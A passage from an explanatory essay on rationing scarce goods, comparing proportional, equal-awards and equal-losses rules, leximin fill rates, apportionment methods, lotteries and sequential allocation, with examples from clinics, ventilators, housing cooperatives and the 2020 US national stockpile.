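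Aumann and Maschler also gave the usual legal rationale for proportional division, which is that it treats every dollar of debt alike, no matter who is owed it. They didn't find this compelling in every case. If the estate is no bigger than the smallest debt, they thought equal division made good sense, since no creditor can get more than the whole estate and the part of a debt above that amount might be irrelevant. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, adopted equal awards as law. Modern bankruptcy law doesn't treat all dollars alike either, because actual procedures rank groups of creditors and divide proportionally only within a group, as *Priority and proportionality in bankruptcy* describes.

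### Merging and splitting

Single examples don't settle much, because each rule looks sensible in some cases. Economists therefore define general properties, called axioms, and prove which rules have them. The axiom most relevant to the proportional rule is that claimants can't gain by regrouping their demands. In the Talmudic case, suppose the largest creditor divides the debt of 300 among three relatives, who each claim 100. Or suppose the smallest and middle creditors pool their debts into a single claim of 300. The table gives the total that the people involved receive before and after each change.

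| Manoeuvre | Proportional rule | Equal-awards rule | Equal-losses rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest creditor splits into three | 100 → 100 | 66.7 → 120 | 150 → 60 |
| Smallest and middle creditors merge | 100 → 100 | 133.3 → 100 | 50 → 100 |

The equal-awards rule rewards splitting a claim because each new creditor gets a share. The equal-losses rule rewards merging claims because a merged creditor bears only one share of the loss. Under the proportional rule, neither splitting nor merging changes the total award.

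Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, studied a slightly different manoeuvre, in which claimants transfer parts of their claims to one another before the division. In their example, three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a supply of 6. The equal-awards rule gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the larger creditors transfers one unit of its claim to the smallest, the claims become 2, 2 and 3 and each creditor gets 2. The two who cooperated now get 4 in total instead of 3.5, so a side payment can leave both better off.

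They proved that, with at least three claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that rules out such gains, uses up the supply, never allocates a negative amount and gives nothing to a claimant with no demand. The theorem covers several earlier results, including one of O'Neill's. It holds even if the rule only has to prevent such gains by pairs of claimants, which matters in practice because two parties can collude more easily than ten.

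With the supply and total demand fixed, if a claimant with demand $b$ hands all of it to a claimant with demand $a$, the pair's joint award can't change, and the one left with no demand gets nothing. So the award for a demand of $a+b$ must equal the award for $a$ plus the award for $b$. An award that adds up in this way and never goes below zero must be a constant multiple of the demand, and the constant must be $s/D$ for the awards to use up the supply. The argument works only with at least three claimants, because two claimants alone always receive the whole supply between them, whatever the rule.

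Without the condition about claimants with no demand, a rationer could ignore demands and divide the supply equally by head. Nobody would gain by passing demand around, because demand would not affect anyone's share.

How much this matters depends on the claimants. A hospital chain can order as one customer or as twelve, and a state can submit one request or one for each county, so a rule shouldn't reward them for splitting or combining their requests. Individual patients can't merge. The property also protects only against dividing a fixed total differently among claimants, so a claimant can still get more under the proportional rule by exaggerating the total.

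Other axioms also lead to the proportional rule. Thomson reports that it is the only rule that gives the same result whether the rationer divides two shipments separately, using the original demands each time, or adds them together and divides once. Each claimant's award must therefore grow linearly with the supply. The award must equal the claimant's full demand when the supply equals $D$, so the slope is $d_i/D$. Equal awards violates this requirement. It gives each of the three creditors 66.7 from an estate of 200, and dividing a second 200 the same way would bring the smallest creditor's total to 133.3 against a debt of 100.

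The proportional rule also gives the same result whether the rationer divides the supply or the shortage. With an estate of 200 and debts of 100, 200 and 300, the executor can either hand out 200 or impose losses of 400. Dividing the 200 equally, up to each person's limit, pays each creditor 66.7. Dividing the losses equally, up to each person's limit, imposes losses of 100, 150 and 150, which pays 0, 50 and 150. The proportional rule pays the same amounts either way, as does the Talmud's rule.

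O'Neill considered a version of first come, first served that draws the order of arrival at random, pays each creditor in full until the money runs out, and averages the results over all possible orders. For the estate of 200, the averages are 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. Thomson describes how the averages approach the proportional awards when the problem is copied many times, so that there are many creditors of each size and a correspondingly larger estate. A random queue with many small claimants therefore gives everyone about the same expected fraction, although in any one draw some are paid in full and others get nothing.

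### What the other rules satisfy

Equal awards has a guarantee that counts against equal fractions. If the supply would be enough for everybody once every larger demand was cut down to a given claimant's, that claimant isn't contributing to the shortage in any obvious sense, and the axiom requires the rationer to meet their demand in full. The clinic that wants 20 doses qualifies, because three clinics wanting 20 would need only 60 of the 100 doses, but the proportional rule gives it 10. According to Thomson, equal awards is the only rule that combines this guarantee with a second condition. If the supply turns out smaller than the rationer announced, treating the announced awards as the new demands must give the same result as starting again from the original demands.

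The proportional rule can also leave small claimants with almost nothing. If one person wants 1 unit, another wants 1,000 and there are 10 to share, the first gets about a hundredth of a unit. Thomson discusses a modest floor, under which each of $n$ claimants should get at least an $n$th of their demand or an $n$th of the supply, whichever is smaller. In the Talmudic case with an estate of 100, that floor is 33.3 for every creditor, but the smallest creditor gets 16.7 under the proportional rule.

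Under the equal-losses rule, awards stay the same if every demand rises by the same amount and the supply doesn't change. If each of the three debts rises by 100, the creditors still get 0, 50 and 150, while the proportional awards change from 33.3, 66.7 and 100 to 44.4, 66.7 and 88.9. Equal losses is the only rule that has this property and also lets a claimant with no demand leave without affecting anybody else. It would suit a rationer who suspects that everyone has padded their order by a similar number of units, though it often gives small claimants nothing.

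Rules other than the proportional rule can also resist manipulation if they need to resist only merging or only splitting of claims. Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar (2025), in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, show that equal awards is the only rule that resists merging, is consistent, and keeps its choice when some of the divisions it rejected become impossible. Consistency means that any subgroup that pools its awards and applies the same rule again gets the same division. They derive matching results for equal losses. An official who worries about merging but not splitting, perhaps because a register fixes the list of claimants, could therefore reasonably use equal awards instead of the proportional rule.

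Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) describe a family of mixed rules in which everyone first receives a fixed baseline, or their full demand if that is smaller, and the rest is divided in proportion to unmet demand. With a baseline of 30, the three creditors get 45.1, 66.7 and 88.2 from the estate of 200. This protects small claimants better than equal fractions do, but claimants can again gain by splitting. If the largest creditor splits into three, they receive 113.3 in total instead of 88.2.

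A modern equal-awards rule appears in work that measures welfare by fill rates. *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies a food bank in New York State whose truck visits distribution sites one after another. Its benchmark is what the truck should leave at each site if the operator knew all the demands in advance. Every site gets the same amount, except that sites wanting less get only what they want, so the three clinics get 20, 40 and 40.

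Maximising the product of the fill rates gives a different answer from maximin, which maximises the smallest one. The product of the fill rates is the product of the amounts divided by the product of the demands. The demands are fixed, so they affect the answer only as caps, and the amounts come out equal wherever no cap applies. This division is also envy-free, meaning no site would rather have what another site got. Equal fractions fail that test, because a clinic that gets 10 of the 20 doses it needs would rather have the 30 that another clinic got.

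The envy test is less persuasive when each site serves many people. If 60 people queue at one site and 120 at another, giving each site 40 meals leaves nobody envious by the formal definition, but people in the longer queue have half the chance of eating. Sinclair and colleagues allow for this with weights, so that a pantry twice as large counts twice, although in their single-good experiments they set every weight to 1 because, they argue, demand already reflects a site's size. If the weights equal the demands, giving each site the same amount per unit of weight again gives every site the same fraction of its demand.

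### Does fairness require proportion?

Some philosophers think that proportional division follows from fairness. Benjamin Curtis defended a version of this view in 2014, drawing on John Broome's theory of claims. Under Curtis's principle, a fair allocator satisfies each claim as fully as possible while treating each claim equally, and he thought this clearly meant proportional division.

Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, deny that Curtis's principle implies proportional division. In their example, a failed bank has 900 euros left and three depositors, Ari, Betty and Claire, who had 800, 400 and 200. Equal awards pays them 350, 350 and 200, the proportional rule pays 514.3, 257.1 and 128.6, and equal losses pays 633.3, 233.3 and 33.3. All three rules distribute the full 900 and give equal amounts to people with equal claims. Each can therefore be described as treating claims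 equally, so Curtis's principle doesn't determine which one to use.

Heilmann and Wintein then tried to help Curtis by making the principle more exact. The economist Peyton Young proved that the proportional rule is the only one that uses up the supply, treats equal claims equally, treats awards and losses the same way, and gives the same result if the supply arrives in instalments and the rationer reduces the claims after each one. Heilmann and Wintein accept that the first three conditions have something to do with fairness, but see no connection between fairness and the instalment condition. They point out that the equal-awards and equal-losses rules also satisfy it.

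Without it, other rules qualify. The adjusted proportional rule, for example, first gives each person whatever would remain if everyone else received their full claim, so Ari gets 300 and the others get nothing. It then divides the remaining 600 in proportion to the reduced claims, which brings the totals to 572.7, 218.2 and 109.1.

Curtis could add that a larger claim must always receive a strictly larger award, which the adjusted rule sometimes violates. Heilmann and Wintein answer with a hybrid that switches to the proportional rule in exactly those cases. The hybrid is ugly because a tiny increase in supply can sharply cut someone's award. Ari gets 228.6 euros when the bank has 400 euros left, but 160.1 when it has ten cents more. One could object that a fair rule shouldn't jump like that. They reply that this objection compares two situations, whereas Curtis's principle only covers what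 an allocator must do in each situation taken by itself. Every informative set of axioms they know of for the proportional rule includes some comparison between situations, so they conclude that no reasonable interpretation of the principle will yield that rule.

They are right that the words "treat each claim equally" don't settle the matter. Their restriction to one situation at a time is less convincing, because it follows from how Curtis phrased his principle. A defender of proportion can rephrase the principle, since people ordinarily expect a fair official to treat similar cases similarly.

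A better defence is to say what counts as one claim. The bank owes 1,400 separate euros, each as binding as the next, rather than three debts to three people. If the allocator treats those euros equally, each gets 64.3 cents, and Ari's 514.3 is the sum over his 800. Heilmann and Wintein might object that this builds the proportional rule into the premise, and in a sense it does. But it also gives a reason for the rule that can be true in some cases and false in others. They themselves say that the proportional rule seems to have some advantages when claims are strict duties, while equal awards may suit goods people need to survive, and equal losses may suit risky investments.

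The defence works when each unit of demand stands for a different person. If the clinics' 200 requested doses are for 200 patients with equally strong claims, treating the units equally is the same as treating the patients equally, and each patient should have the same one-half chance whichever clinic they attend. The small clinic can't object that it didn't cause the shortage, since each of its patients wants one dose, just like each patient at the large clinic. The defence fails when the three demands are the amounts of food that three people want for themselves. If one person wants 120 kilograms of rice and another wants 20, the mathematics gives no reason to think that every kilogram requested deserves the same consideration.

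## What if equal fractions are impossible?

Proportional division assumes that the rationer can split the good as finely as necessary and send any amount to any claimant. But nobody can split a ventilator, and a depot may have no road to the clinic that needs its stock. The maximin criterion still applies in such cases, but it no longer leads to the proportional rule, and sometimes it ranks every possible allocation equally.

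### Supply that cannot reach everyone

Suppose three clinics each need 100 units of a drug. A northern depot holds 10 units and can reach only the first clinic. A southern depot holds 90 and can reach only the other two. If the stock could be moved freely, each clinic would get a third of its demand. But the first clinic can't get more than 10 units, so no allocation has a minimum fill rate above 10 percent. As in the earlier case of the clinic whose refrigerator holds only 24 doses, plain maximin requires nothing more once each clinic has 10 units, even if the other 70 stay in the southern depot.

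Leximin breaks such ties, so it gives the clinics 10, 45 and 45. In the refrigerator case, the third clinic gets its 24 doses, and the other two get 19 of 20 and 57 of 60, or 95 percent of what each wants.

A computer can find the best minimum with a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by constants. Write $y_{ij}$ for the amount that depot $j$ ships to claimant $i$, which is zero if there is no route, and $s_j$ for the depot's stock. The programme is

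$$\max\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \ge t\,d_i, \quad x_i = \sum_j y_{ij} \le d_i, \quad \sum_i y_{ij} \le s_j, \quad y_{ij} \ge 0.$$

The variable $t$ can't exceed anyone's fill rate, so maximizing it makes it equal to the lowest fill rate. In the example, $t$ is 0.1.

To reach the leximin allocation, the rationer raises everyone's fill rate together until some claimant's rate can go no higher, freezes that claimant's rate, and continues with the rest. The first clinic stops at 10 percent, when the northern depot is empty. The other two continue to 45 percent, when the southern depot is empty. Network engineers call this progressive filling. *Max-Min Fair Resource Allocation in Millimetre-Wave Backhauls* (2017) applies it to data traffic, raising all the transmission rates in small steps and freezing a flow's rate when its demand is met or when the radio links it shares are full.

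Linear programming goes straight to the next stopping point, but its answer doesn't directly show whom to freeze. The software might return 10, 10 and 80, with the first two clinics at the minimum. Freezing both would needlessly leave the second clinic with a tenth of its demand. One safe test is to compute how high each claimant at the minimum could go while everyone else stays at $t$ or above.

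Testing with the solution's dual values takes less computation. They measure how much $t$ would rise if the rationer relaxed a constraint slightly. If the first clinic could fall one unit short of its target, $t$ would rise from 10 to 11 percent, but allowing the second clinic the same shortfall would not change $t$. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) shows that a claimant with a positive dual value must stay at the current minimum in the leximin solution, and that there is always at least one such claimant. Each round therefore fixes at least one claimant's fill rate, so $n$ claimants need at most $n$ rounds.

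As long as the good is divisible, the fill rates are unique. If two sets of fill rates tied for best, such as 10, 30 and 60 percent and 10, 60 and 30 percent, the rationer could average the two allocations and get 10, 45 and 45, which is better than either. *Max-min Fair Rate Allocation and Routing in Energy Harvesting Networks* (2014) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to explain to a disappointed claimant. Under it, nobody's rate can go up unless the rationer breaks a constraint or lowers the rate of someone who is no better off.

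Supply can also be tied to a time instead of a place. *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2022) studies groups that pool computer servers, whose idle hours can't be saved for later. Suppose four teams each contribute one server a day for four days. The first team wants four servers on the first day and none afterwards, and the others want two each every day. Dividing the servers equally each day among the teams that want them gives the first team 1 server-day and the others 5 each. If the teams plan all four days together, everyone gets 4. Li and colleagues measure each team's total relative to what it contributed, not what it wanted, but the leximin calculation works in the same way. They also prove that a team may get as little as half of what it would have had by keeping its own servers, and that no maximin rule can guarantee more than half.

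### Goods that come in whole units

Suppose three hospitals need 3, 8 and 14 ventilators and there are 10. Equal fractions would be 1.2, 3.2 and 5.6. The largest remainder method rounds these by first giving each hospital the whole part of its share (1, 3 and 5). It then gives the last ventilator to the third hospital, which has the largest leftover fraction, whereas maximin gives it to the first.

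| Demand | Equal fraction | Largest remainder | Fill rate | Largest minimum fill rate | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3 | 38% | 3 | 38% |
| 14 | 5.6 | 6 | 43% | 5 | 36% |

To guarantee every hospital a fill rate of $t$, the rationer has to give each one at least $t$ times its demand, rounded up to a whole ventilator. The best guarantee is the largest $t$ for which these amounts total at most 10. That is 5/14, which requires 1.07, 2.86 and 5 ventilators, or 2, 3 and 5 after rounding. Any higher guarantee would require a sixth ventilator for the third hospital and at least 11 in total.

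This is the method John Quincy Adams proposed for sharing out seats in the US House of Representatives. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Dividing the indivisible*, class it as a divisor method. It divides every state's population by a common number, rounds each result up, and adjusts the number until the seats add up to the right total. For the ventilators the common number is 2.8, which is 1 divided by 5/14. The method is easy to carry out by hand, because the rationer can give each ventilator in turn to whichever hospital has the lowest fill rate so far. If two hospitals tie for the lowest rate and only one ventilator is left, a fair draw can decide.

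Rounding up favours small claimants, because an extra unit is a large part of a small claim. It nearly doubles the first hospital's amount, from 1.07 to 2, but raises the second's by only 5 percent. Wintein and Heilmann show the same effect with a will that promises 11, 89 and 5 horses to three heirs when only 15 are left. Adams's method gives them 2, 12 and 1, which is 18, 13 and 20 percent of what each was promised. Thomas Jefferson's method, which rounds down, gives them 1, 14 and 0 and so favours the largest claim.

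Any division of whole units has to favour somebody. Wintein and Heilmann object only to methods that repeatedly favour the same kind of claimant. They follow Peyton Young and the mathematician Michel Balinski, who concluded that Daniel Webster's method, which rounds to the nearest whole number, is the only unbiased divisor method. For the ventilators, Webster's method gives 1, 3 and 6, the same as the largest remainder method.

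Under largest remainder, an heir can lose a horse because the estate grew. If heirs promised 6, 6 and 1 horses have to share 5, they get 2, 2 and 1. If there are 6 horses to share, they get 3, 3 and 0. The third heir can also lose a horse because one of the others gave up part of a claim. Balinski and Young proved that divisor methods, including Adams's, are the only ones that avoid this paradox and two related ones.

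The choice between maximising the lowest fill rate and minimising the gap between the highest and the lowest made no difference with a divisible good, but it does with the ventilators. Moving from largest remainder to maximin raises the lowest fill rate by about 2 percentage points but widens the gap from 10 points to 31.

The proportional rule's protection against splitting also disappears. If the third hospital files two requests for 7 ventilators each, maximin gives each request 3, so the hospital gets 6 instead of 5 and the first hospital drops to 1. The main argument for Adams's method is that it gives everyone at least one unit when there are enough units to do so. Someone dividing many shipments among hospitals of different sizes should probably use Webster's method, because Adams's method would regularly give patients at small hospitals the better chance.

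### Fewer units than claimants

If two ventilators arrive for the three hospitals, the minimum fill rate is zero whatever the rationer does, as it was with Harsanyi's single course of antibiotic. Leaving both ventilators unused scores as well as any other choice. Adams's method doesn't help, because it rounds every claim up to at least one, which would take three ventilators. Leximin does choose, but its choice is odd, because the hospital with the most patients in need gets nothing. It gives one ventilator each to the hospitals that want 3 and 8, which makes the second-lowest fill rate an eighth. Sending one to the largest hospital would make that rate a fourteenth or less.

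When a good can't be divided, a lottery can raise the minimum expected fill rate. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Giving it to one of them outright produces fill rates of 1 and 0, so the minimum is 0. A coin toss gives each patient an expected fill rate (the average over the possible results) of one half, so the minimum expected fill rate is also one half. The expected minimum fill rate, the average of the lowest fill rate in each result, is still 0 because one patient always ends up without a kidney. Economists call fairness in people's prospects ex-ante fairness and fairness in what they end up with ex-post fairness.

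Lotteries can also give claimants equal fractions on average when there are more units than claimants. Under the theory of Benjamin Curtis, who defended proportional division, each claimant first gets the whole-number part of their proportional share. A lottery then allocates the remaining units, and each claimant's chance of getting one equals the fractional part of their share. The three hospitals would get 1, 3 and 5 of the 10 ventilators for certain and would have chances of 20, 20 and 60 percent of getting the last one. Every hospital then has an expected fill rate of 40 percent, whereas Adams's method gives the third hospital only 35.7 percent. However, the lowest fill rate after the draw averages 33.8 percent, which is lower than the 35.7 percent under Adams's method.

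If several units are left over, the rationer must draw a group of winners. In Curtis's example, as Wintein and Heilmann present it, four items are available, but three people have been promised 9, 8 and 3. If the items are computers, the proportional shares are 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6, so two computers are left after the whole units are handed out. The lottery must give the three people chances of 80, 60 and 60 percent of getting one of these, without giving anyone both. It does so by choosing the first and second person 40 percent of the time, the first and third 40 percent, and the second and third 20 percent. Curtis showed that a suitable lottery always exists.

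### The dispute over the weights

John Broome, whose theory Curtis drew on, argued that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. In one of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Ann would gain 25 years of life from a kidney and Bonny would gain 20, but Broome would say that both have an equally strong claim to have their lives saved. The only way to satisfy those claims equally is to give the kidney to nobody. Broome accepted this, but he thought fairness was only one moral consideration, and here the benefit of saving a life outweighs it. So the right thing is to hold a lottery with equal chances.

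In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller argues that many critics have misread this argument. They take Broome to mean that a chance of a kidney is a substitute for the kidney, and they object that someone who loses the draw has received nothing. On Piller's reading, Broome needs only the claim that giving people equal chances is one relevant way of treating them equally. Equal chances don't make the outcome equal, so a lottery is always less fair than withholding the good from everyone. The critics' objection does apply to expected fill rates, because recording a 50% chance of a kidney as a fill rate of one half treats the chance as half a kidney.

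For claims that differ in strength, Broome recommended a weighted lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case in which one dose of medicine could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery has roughly a one in a thousand chance of letting someone die to save a finger. Hooker thought it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

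Piller answers that Broome's theory agrees with Hooker about this case. Fairness concerns outcomes as well as chances, and when claims are very unequal, a lottery could produce a far more unfair outcome than meeting the stronger claim would. Weighted lotteries make more sense when claims are close. Suppose two colleagues finish a job early and one can go home. If one did slightly more of the work, Piller doesn't think fairness requires sending that person home without giving the other a chance.

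Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, raised the practical objection that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. They also argued that Broome's theory rules out the methods that might help. According to Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, comparing their cases shows the difficulty most clearly. Someone who would lose an arm without the medicine should have a better chance of getting it than someone who would lose a finger, but nobody knows how much better. Since fairness can't require the impossible, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood concluded that it doesn't require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

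Sharadin replies that the lottery needs only the relative strengths of claims, which are sometimes easy to judge. Two people who will both die without the medicine have equal claims, whatever number is assigned to them. He also points out that the objection would count equally against dividing grain or money in proportion to claims, which most of Broome's critics accept. He thinks the objection shows that people lack a good account of how strong claims are, not that the requirement is wrong. If they can't calculate exactly, they can use rules of thumb that come close.

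That is a good defence of Broome's principle, but it doesn't help the official much. Giving a single dose to the person with the strongest claim only requires ranking the claims, and it is easy to rank a life above a finger, but a weighted lottery requires a ratio. Sharadin answers that any theory will need ratios for divisible goods anyway, but a transplant committee never divides anything. The weights are easy to compute when the claims are equally strong and differ only in the number of patients behind them, which is the case that fill rates suit best. A hospital that needs 14 ventilators then has twice the claim of one that needs 7.

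Wintein and Heilmann propose replacing weighted lotteries with a method that multiplies the amount of each claim by its strength and applies Webster's method to the results. A single dose then goes to the person with the strongest claim, and ties are settled by a draw with equal chances. When there are several units to divide, the method again needs numerical strengths. The obvious objection is that a claimant whose claim is only slightly stronger gets everything. Wintein and Heilmann reply that people accept this for parliamentary seats, gold medals and competitive bids. The comparison with medals isn't convincing, because a race is meant to find out who is fastest, and allocating medicine has no such purpose.

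Repetition widens the difference between the two approaches. Suppose one ventilator arrives each month for ten months and the rationer applies Webster's method to each one separately. The hospital that needs 14 gets all ten. Drawing lots each month with weights of 3, 8 and 14 would give the hospitals 1.2, 3.2 and 5.6 ventilators on average. Webster's method would come close to these averages without relying on chance if the rationer counted the ventilators already delivered.

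### When everyone gets one, but some are better

In other cases there is one item for each claimant but the items differ in quality. In Uruguay's housing cooperatives, for example, families help construct a building and then divide the apartments, generally without using prices. Every family gets one apartment, so every fill rate is 1 and the minimum fill rate can't distinguish between allocations. Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2025), in *Rawlsian Assignments*, instead measure a family's position by where its apartment comes in its own ranking of all the apartments. The cooperatives are also closer than a vaccine shipment to the cooperation Rawls had in mind, because the families produced the building together.

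Their Rawlsian assignment is a lottery that first minimises the highest probability that any family gets its last choice, then the second-highest, and so on. It then does the same for the probability of getting one of the bottom two choices, then the bottom three, up to the top of the list. As with leximin fill rates, there is only one such assignment, because averaging two different tied assignments would produce a better one. Their algorithm finds the lowest achievable probability, fixes it for the families who can't go below it, and repeats. For 42 families, this could require solving as many as 37,926 linear programmes.

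An earlier version of the paper, Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2023), includes an example with three families and apartments A, B and C. Two families prefer A, then B, then C, and the third prefers B, then C, then A. Under the probabilistic serial rule, a standard lottery method, each of the first two families has a one-third chance of its last choice, C, while the third has a two-thirds chance of its favourite, B. The Rawlsian assignment gives C to the third family for certain and lets the other two draw lots for A and B. No family gets its last choice, but the third no longer has any chance of its favourite.

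Demeulemeester and Pereyra tested the rules on the rankings that 408 families had submitted in 24 cooperatives of 4 to 42 families. The probabilistic serial rule gave at least one family some chance of its last choice in 22 cooperatives, and the Rawlsian assignment did so in 3. In a cooperative of 39 families, the Rawlsian assignment gave every family its 14th choice or better, while the probabilistic serial rule would on average have left 8 families with their 15th choice or worse. In the average cooperative, 35 percent of families had a better lottery under the Rawlsian assignment and 9 percent had a better one under the probabilistic serial rule, however much they cared about each step in the ranking. For the remaining families, which lottery was better depended on how much they cared about each step.

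But the Rawlsian assignment gave fewer families their first choice. It also created envy, which the probabilistic serial rule never does by the standard definition. On average, 58 percent of families in a cooperative could prefer another family's lottery to their own, depending on how they valued the apartments, and 36 percent would prefer another family's lottery however they valued the apartments. A family can also gain by submitting a false ranking.

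The cooperatives already used a rule that avoids very low choices, so the practical gain from the Rawlsian assignment would be smaller than the comparison suggests. The existing rule picks an assignment with the highest total satisfaction among those that make the worst choice anyone receives as good as possible. In one cooperative of 26 families, the worst choice anyone received was the 13th under both rules, but two families received it under the existing rule and one under the Rawlsian assignment.

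Rankings don't show how much worse one apartment is than another. In a building of similar apartments, a family's 13th choice may be almost as good as its first. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that no rule that treats families with identical rankings identically can maximise the worst-off family's satisfaction for every set of preference strengths consistent with the rankings.

*Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) proposes a fairness condition based on how people rank the objects. If one person ranks an object higher than another does, the first can have it only if the second gets something they prefer to it. Otherwise, the second person would rather have the object than what they got, even though it is further down their list than the first person's. An allocation that meets this condition always exists, and a standard matching algorithm finds one, but in general no rule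 that meets it can ensure that nobody gains by misreporting their ranking.

### Several goods at once

An injection takes a dose and a syringe, so a clinic that gets 60 percent of the doses it needs and 20 percent of the syringes can treat only 20 percent of its patients. When claimants need goods in fixed proportions, their overall fill rate is the lowest of their fill rates for the separate goods, and more of the other goods does not raise it. Hinojosa and Mármol (2014) study rationing with several goods in *Multi-commodity rationing problems with maxmin payoffs*.

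Rationing each good separately can waste supplies. Suppose three clinics have 100 patients each, and two inject a vaccine while the third gives it as a nasal spray. There are 150 doses and 40 syringes. Equal fractions of each good would give every clinic 50 doses and each injecting clinic 20 syringes. The injecting clinics could then treat 20 patients each, leaving 30 doses unused at each, while the third clinic treated 50. If the rationer instead applies leximin to the number of patients treated, the injecting clinics still treat 20 each because the syringes run out, but the third treats all 100 of its patients, and the three clinics use 140 doses in total.

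Computer scientists face the same problem when users share processors, disk space and bandwidth. A well-known solution, dominant resource fairness, applies maximin to users' dominant shares. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they receive of any resource's total supply.

Suppose two hospital wards share 90 nurse shifts and 180 oxygen cylinders. Each patient in the first ward needs 1 shift and 4 cylinders, and each patient in the second needs 3 shifts and 2 cylinders. A patient in the first ward takes 1/90 of the shifts and 1/45 of the cylinders, so that ward's dominant resource is oxygen. A patient in the second takes 1/30 of the shifts and 1/90 of the cylinders, so its dominant resource is nurse shifts. If all the shifts are used, the dominant shares are equal when the first ward treats 30 patients and the second treats 20. The first ward then uses two thirds of the oxygen,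 and the second uses two thirds of the shifts.

If the hospital instead gave each ward half of everything, the wards would treat 22.5 and 15 patients. Dominant resource fairness never leaves anyone worse off than an equal split would. With $n$ users, giving each a dominant share of $1/n$ uses at most $1/n$ of any resource per user, so it is always possible, and the rule raises shares from there.

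But dominant resource fairness doesn't maximise the minimum fill rate. Suppose 60 patients are waiting in the first ward and 30 in the second. Treating 36 and 18 uses all the shifts and cylinders and gives each ward a fill rate of 60 percent. Dominant resource fairness gives them 50 and 67 percent, because it ignores how many patients are waiting unless a ward runs out of them. If there is only one good, the dominant share is the amount received divided by the supply, and the rule becomes the equal-awards rule. Dominant resource fairness makes sense for users with equal rights to a computer, but a ward with twice as many patients has a reason to ask for more.

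## What should a rationer do when demands arrive one at a time?

To give everyone the same fraction of their demand, the rationer has to know the total demand. Suppose an official has 100 doses and three clinics will order 20, 60 and 120. If the official knows all three orders in advance, each clinic can get half of what it orders. If only the order for 20 has come in and that clinic needs an answer today, the official has to guess how much to hold back for the others.

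### Food trucks and the national stockpile

Lien and colleagues studied this problem for a food bank's delivery round. A truck visits a series of agencies in a fixed order, and the driver learns how much each one wants only on arrival. Liang and Lyu (2022), in *From Efficiency to Fairness*, attribute this late notice partly to a lack of staff at the agencies. The driver decides on the spot how much to unload and doesn't come back. Unloading too much at the early stops can empty the truck before the last one, and unloading too little can leave food on board at the end.

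FEMA had the same problem in the spring of 2020, spread over weeks and a whole country. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, need quickly exceeded the supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, which the government had designed only to supplement state and local stocks. Chicago Booth reports that a year's normal supply of protective equipment ran out in weeks. Projections from 1 April had demand peaking in the first week of April in five states and after 21 April in 20 others. But according to Roll Call's *The national stockpile is out of supplies to give to the states* (2020), the stockpile had stopped shipping to states by 9 April and was keeping a small reserve for federal workers.

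The shipments mostly didn't follow the states' requests. Health department staff said that the first two were divided by 2010 Census population, as ContagionLive's *Strategic National Stockpile Failures* describes, and that the third was a "final push" with no clear basis. Arkansas got 28,051 N95 respirators in each of the first two shipments, 60,450 in the final push, and no ventilators, according to the House Oversight Committee's *SNS PPE Distribution Report* (2020). MedCity News (2020) reported that Massachusetts received 100 of the 1,700 ventilators it had requested, a fill rate of 6 percent. Some public health officials complained that the stockpile's managers had responded to states without urgency, and the health department's inspector general later audited the response (HHS OIG, 2023).

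A census-based plan fixes each state's amount before anyone knows how much the state will need. Manshadi and colleagues report that FEMA's initial formula was a fixed percentage of each state's estimated need. The two are equivalent only if officials estimated need from population alone. The difference matters because fixing the amounts in advance works much worse than fixing the percentage.

In Manshadi and colleagues' model, claimants arrive one at a time and truthfully reveal their demands. The rationer knows how likely each pattern of demands is, but not which one will occur, and can't take back anything already given out. That last assumption suits masks better than ventilators, which can be returned. By April 2020, after an early surge, Washington State was returning 400 ventilators to the stockpile, and California was lending the stockpile 500.

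### Two ways to average

Under uncertainty, the same policy (a rule for how much to give each claimant in light of what has happened so far) leads to different fill rates depending on what demands turn up. The rationer therefore needs a way of scoring a policy over all the possibilities. The coin toss for a kidney had two different scores. Its expected minimum fill rate, which averages the lowest fill rate in each possible case, was 0, and its minimum expected fill rate, the lowest of the claimants' own averages, was one half. In symbols, the two measures are

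$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \frac{x_i}{d_i}\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_i\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{x_i}{d_i}\Big].$$

The expected minimum fill rate is never higher than the lowest expected fill rate, because the minimum in any case is no higher than any particular claimant's fill rate. The two are equal only if the same claimant does worst, or ties for worst, in every case. A large gap means that different claimants do worst in different cases.

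Manshadi and colleagues mostly use the expected minimum, because a state goes through a pandemic once. A policy can have a high minimum expected fill rate and still treat somebody badly in every possible case, which doesn't help the unlucky state. The minimum expected fill rate makes more sense when the same truck makes the same round every week. Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel add in *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies* that a rationer who maximises the expected minimum on a repeated round may be too conservative, holding back food that could have raised everyone's average fill rate.

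Averaging over weeks assumes that a good week makes up for a bad one. That is reasonable for a pantry with storage and regular clients, who can stretch a large delivery, but less so for a soup kitchen, where the people who went hungry one week may not be the ones who eat well the next.

### What not knowing costs

Manshadi and colleagues use an example with two claimants to show how uncertainty about demand can worsen rationing. Suppose the claimants are coastal towns with a hurricane approaching. The supply is 1, and any town the storm hits needs all of it. The storm is equally likely to miss both towns, hit only the first, or hit both, so the demands are (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1).

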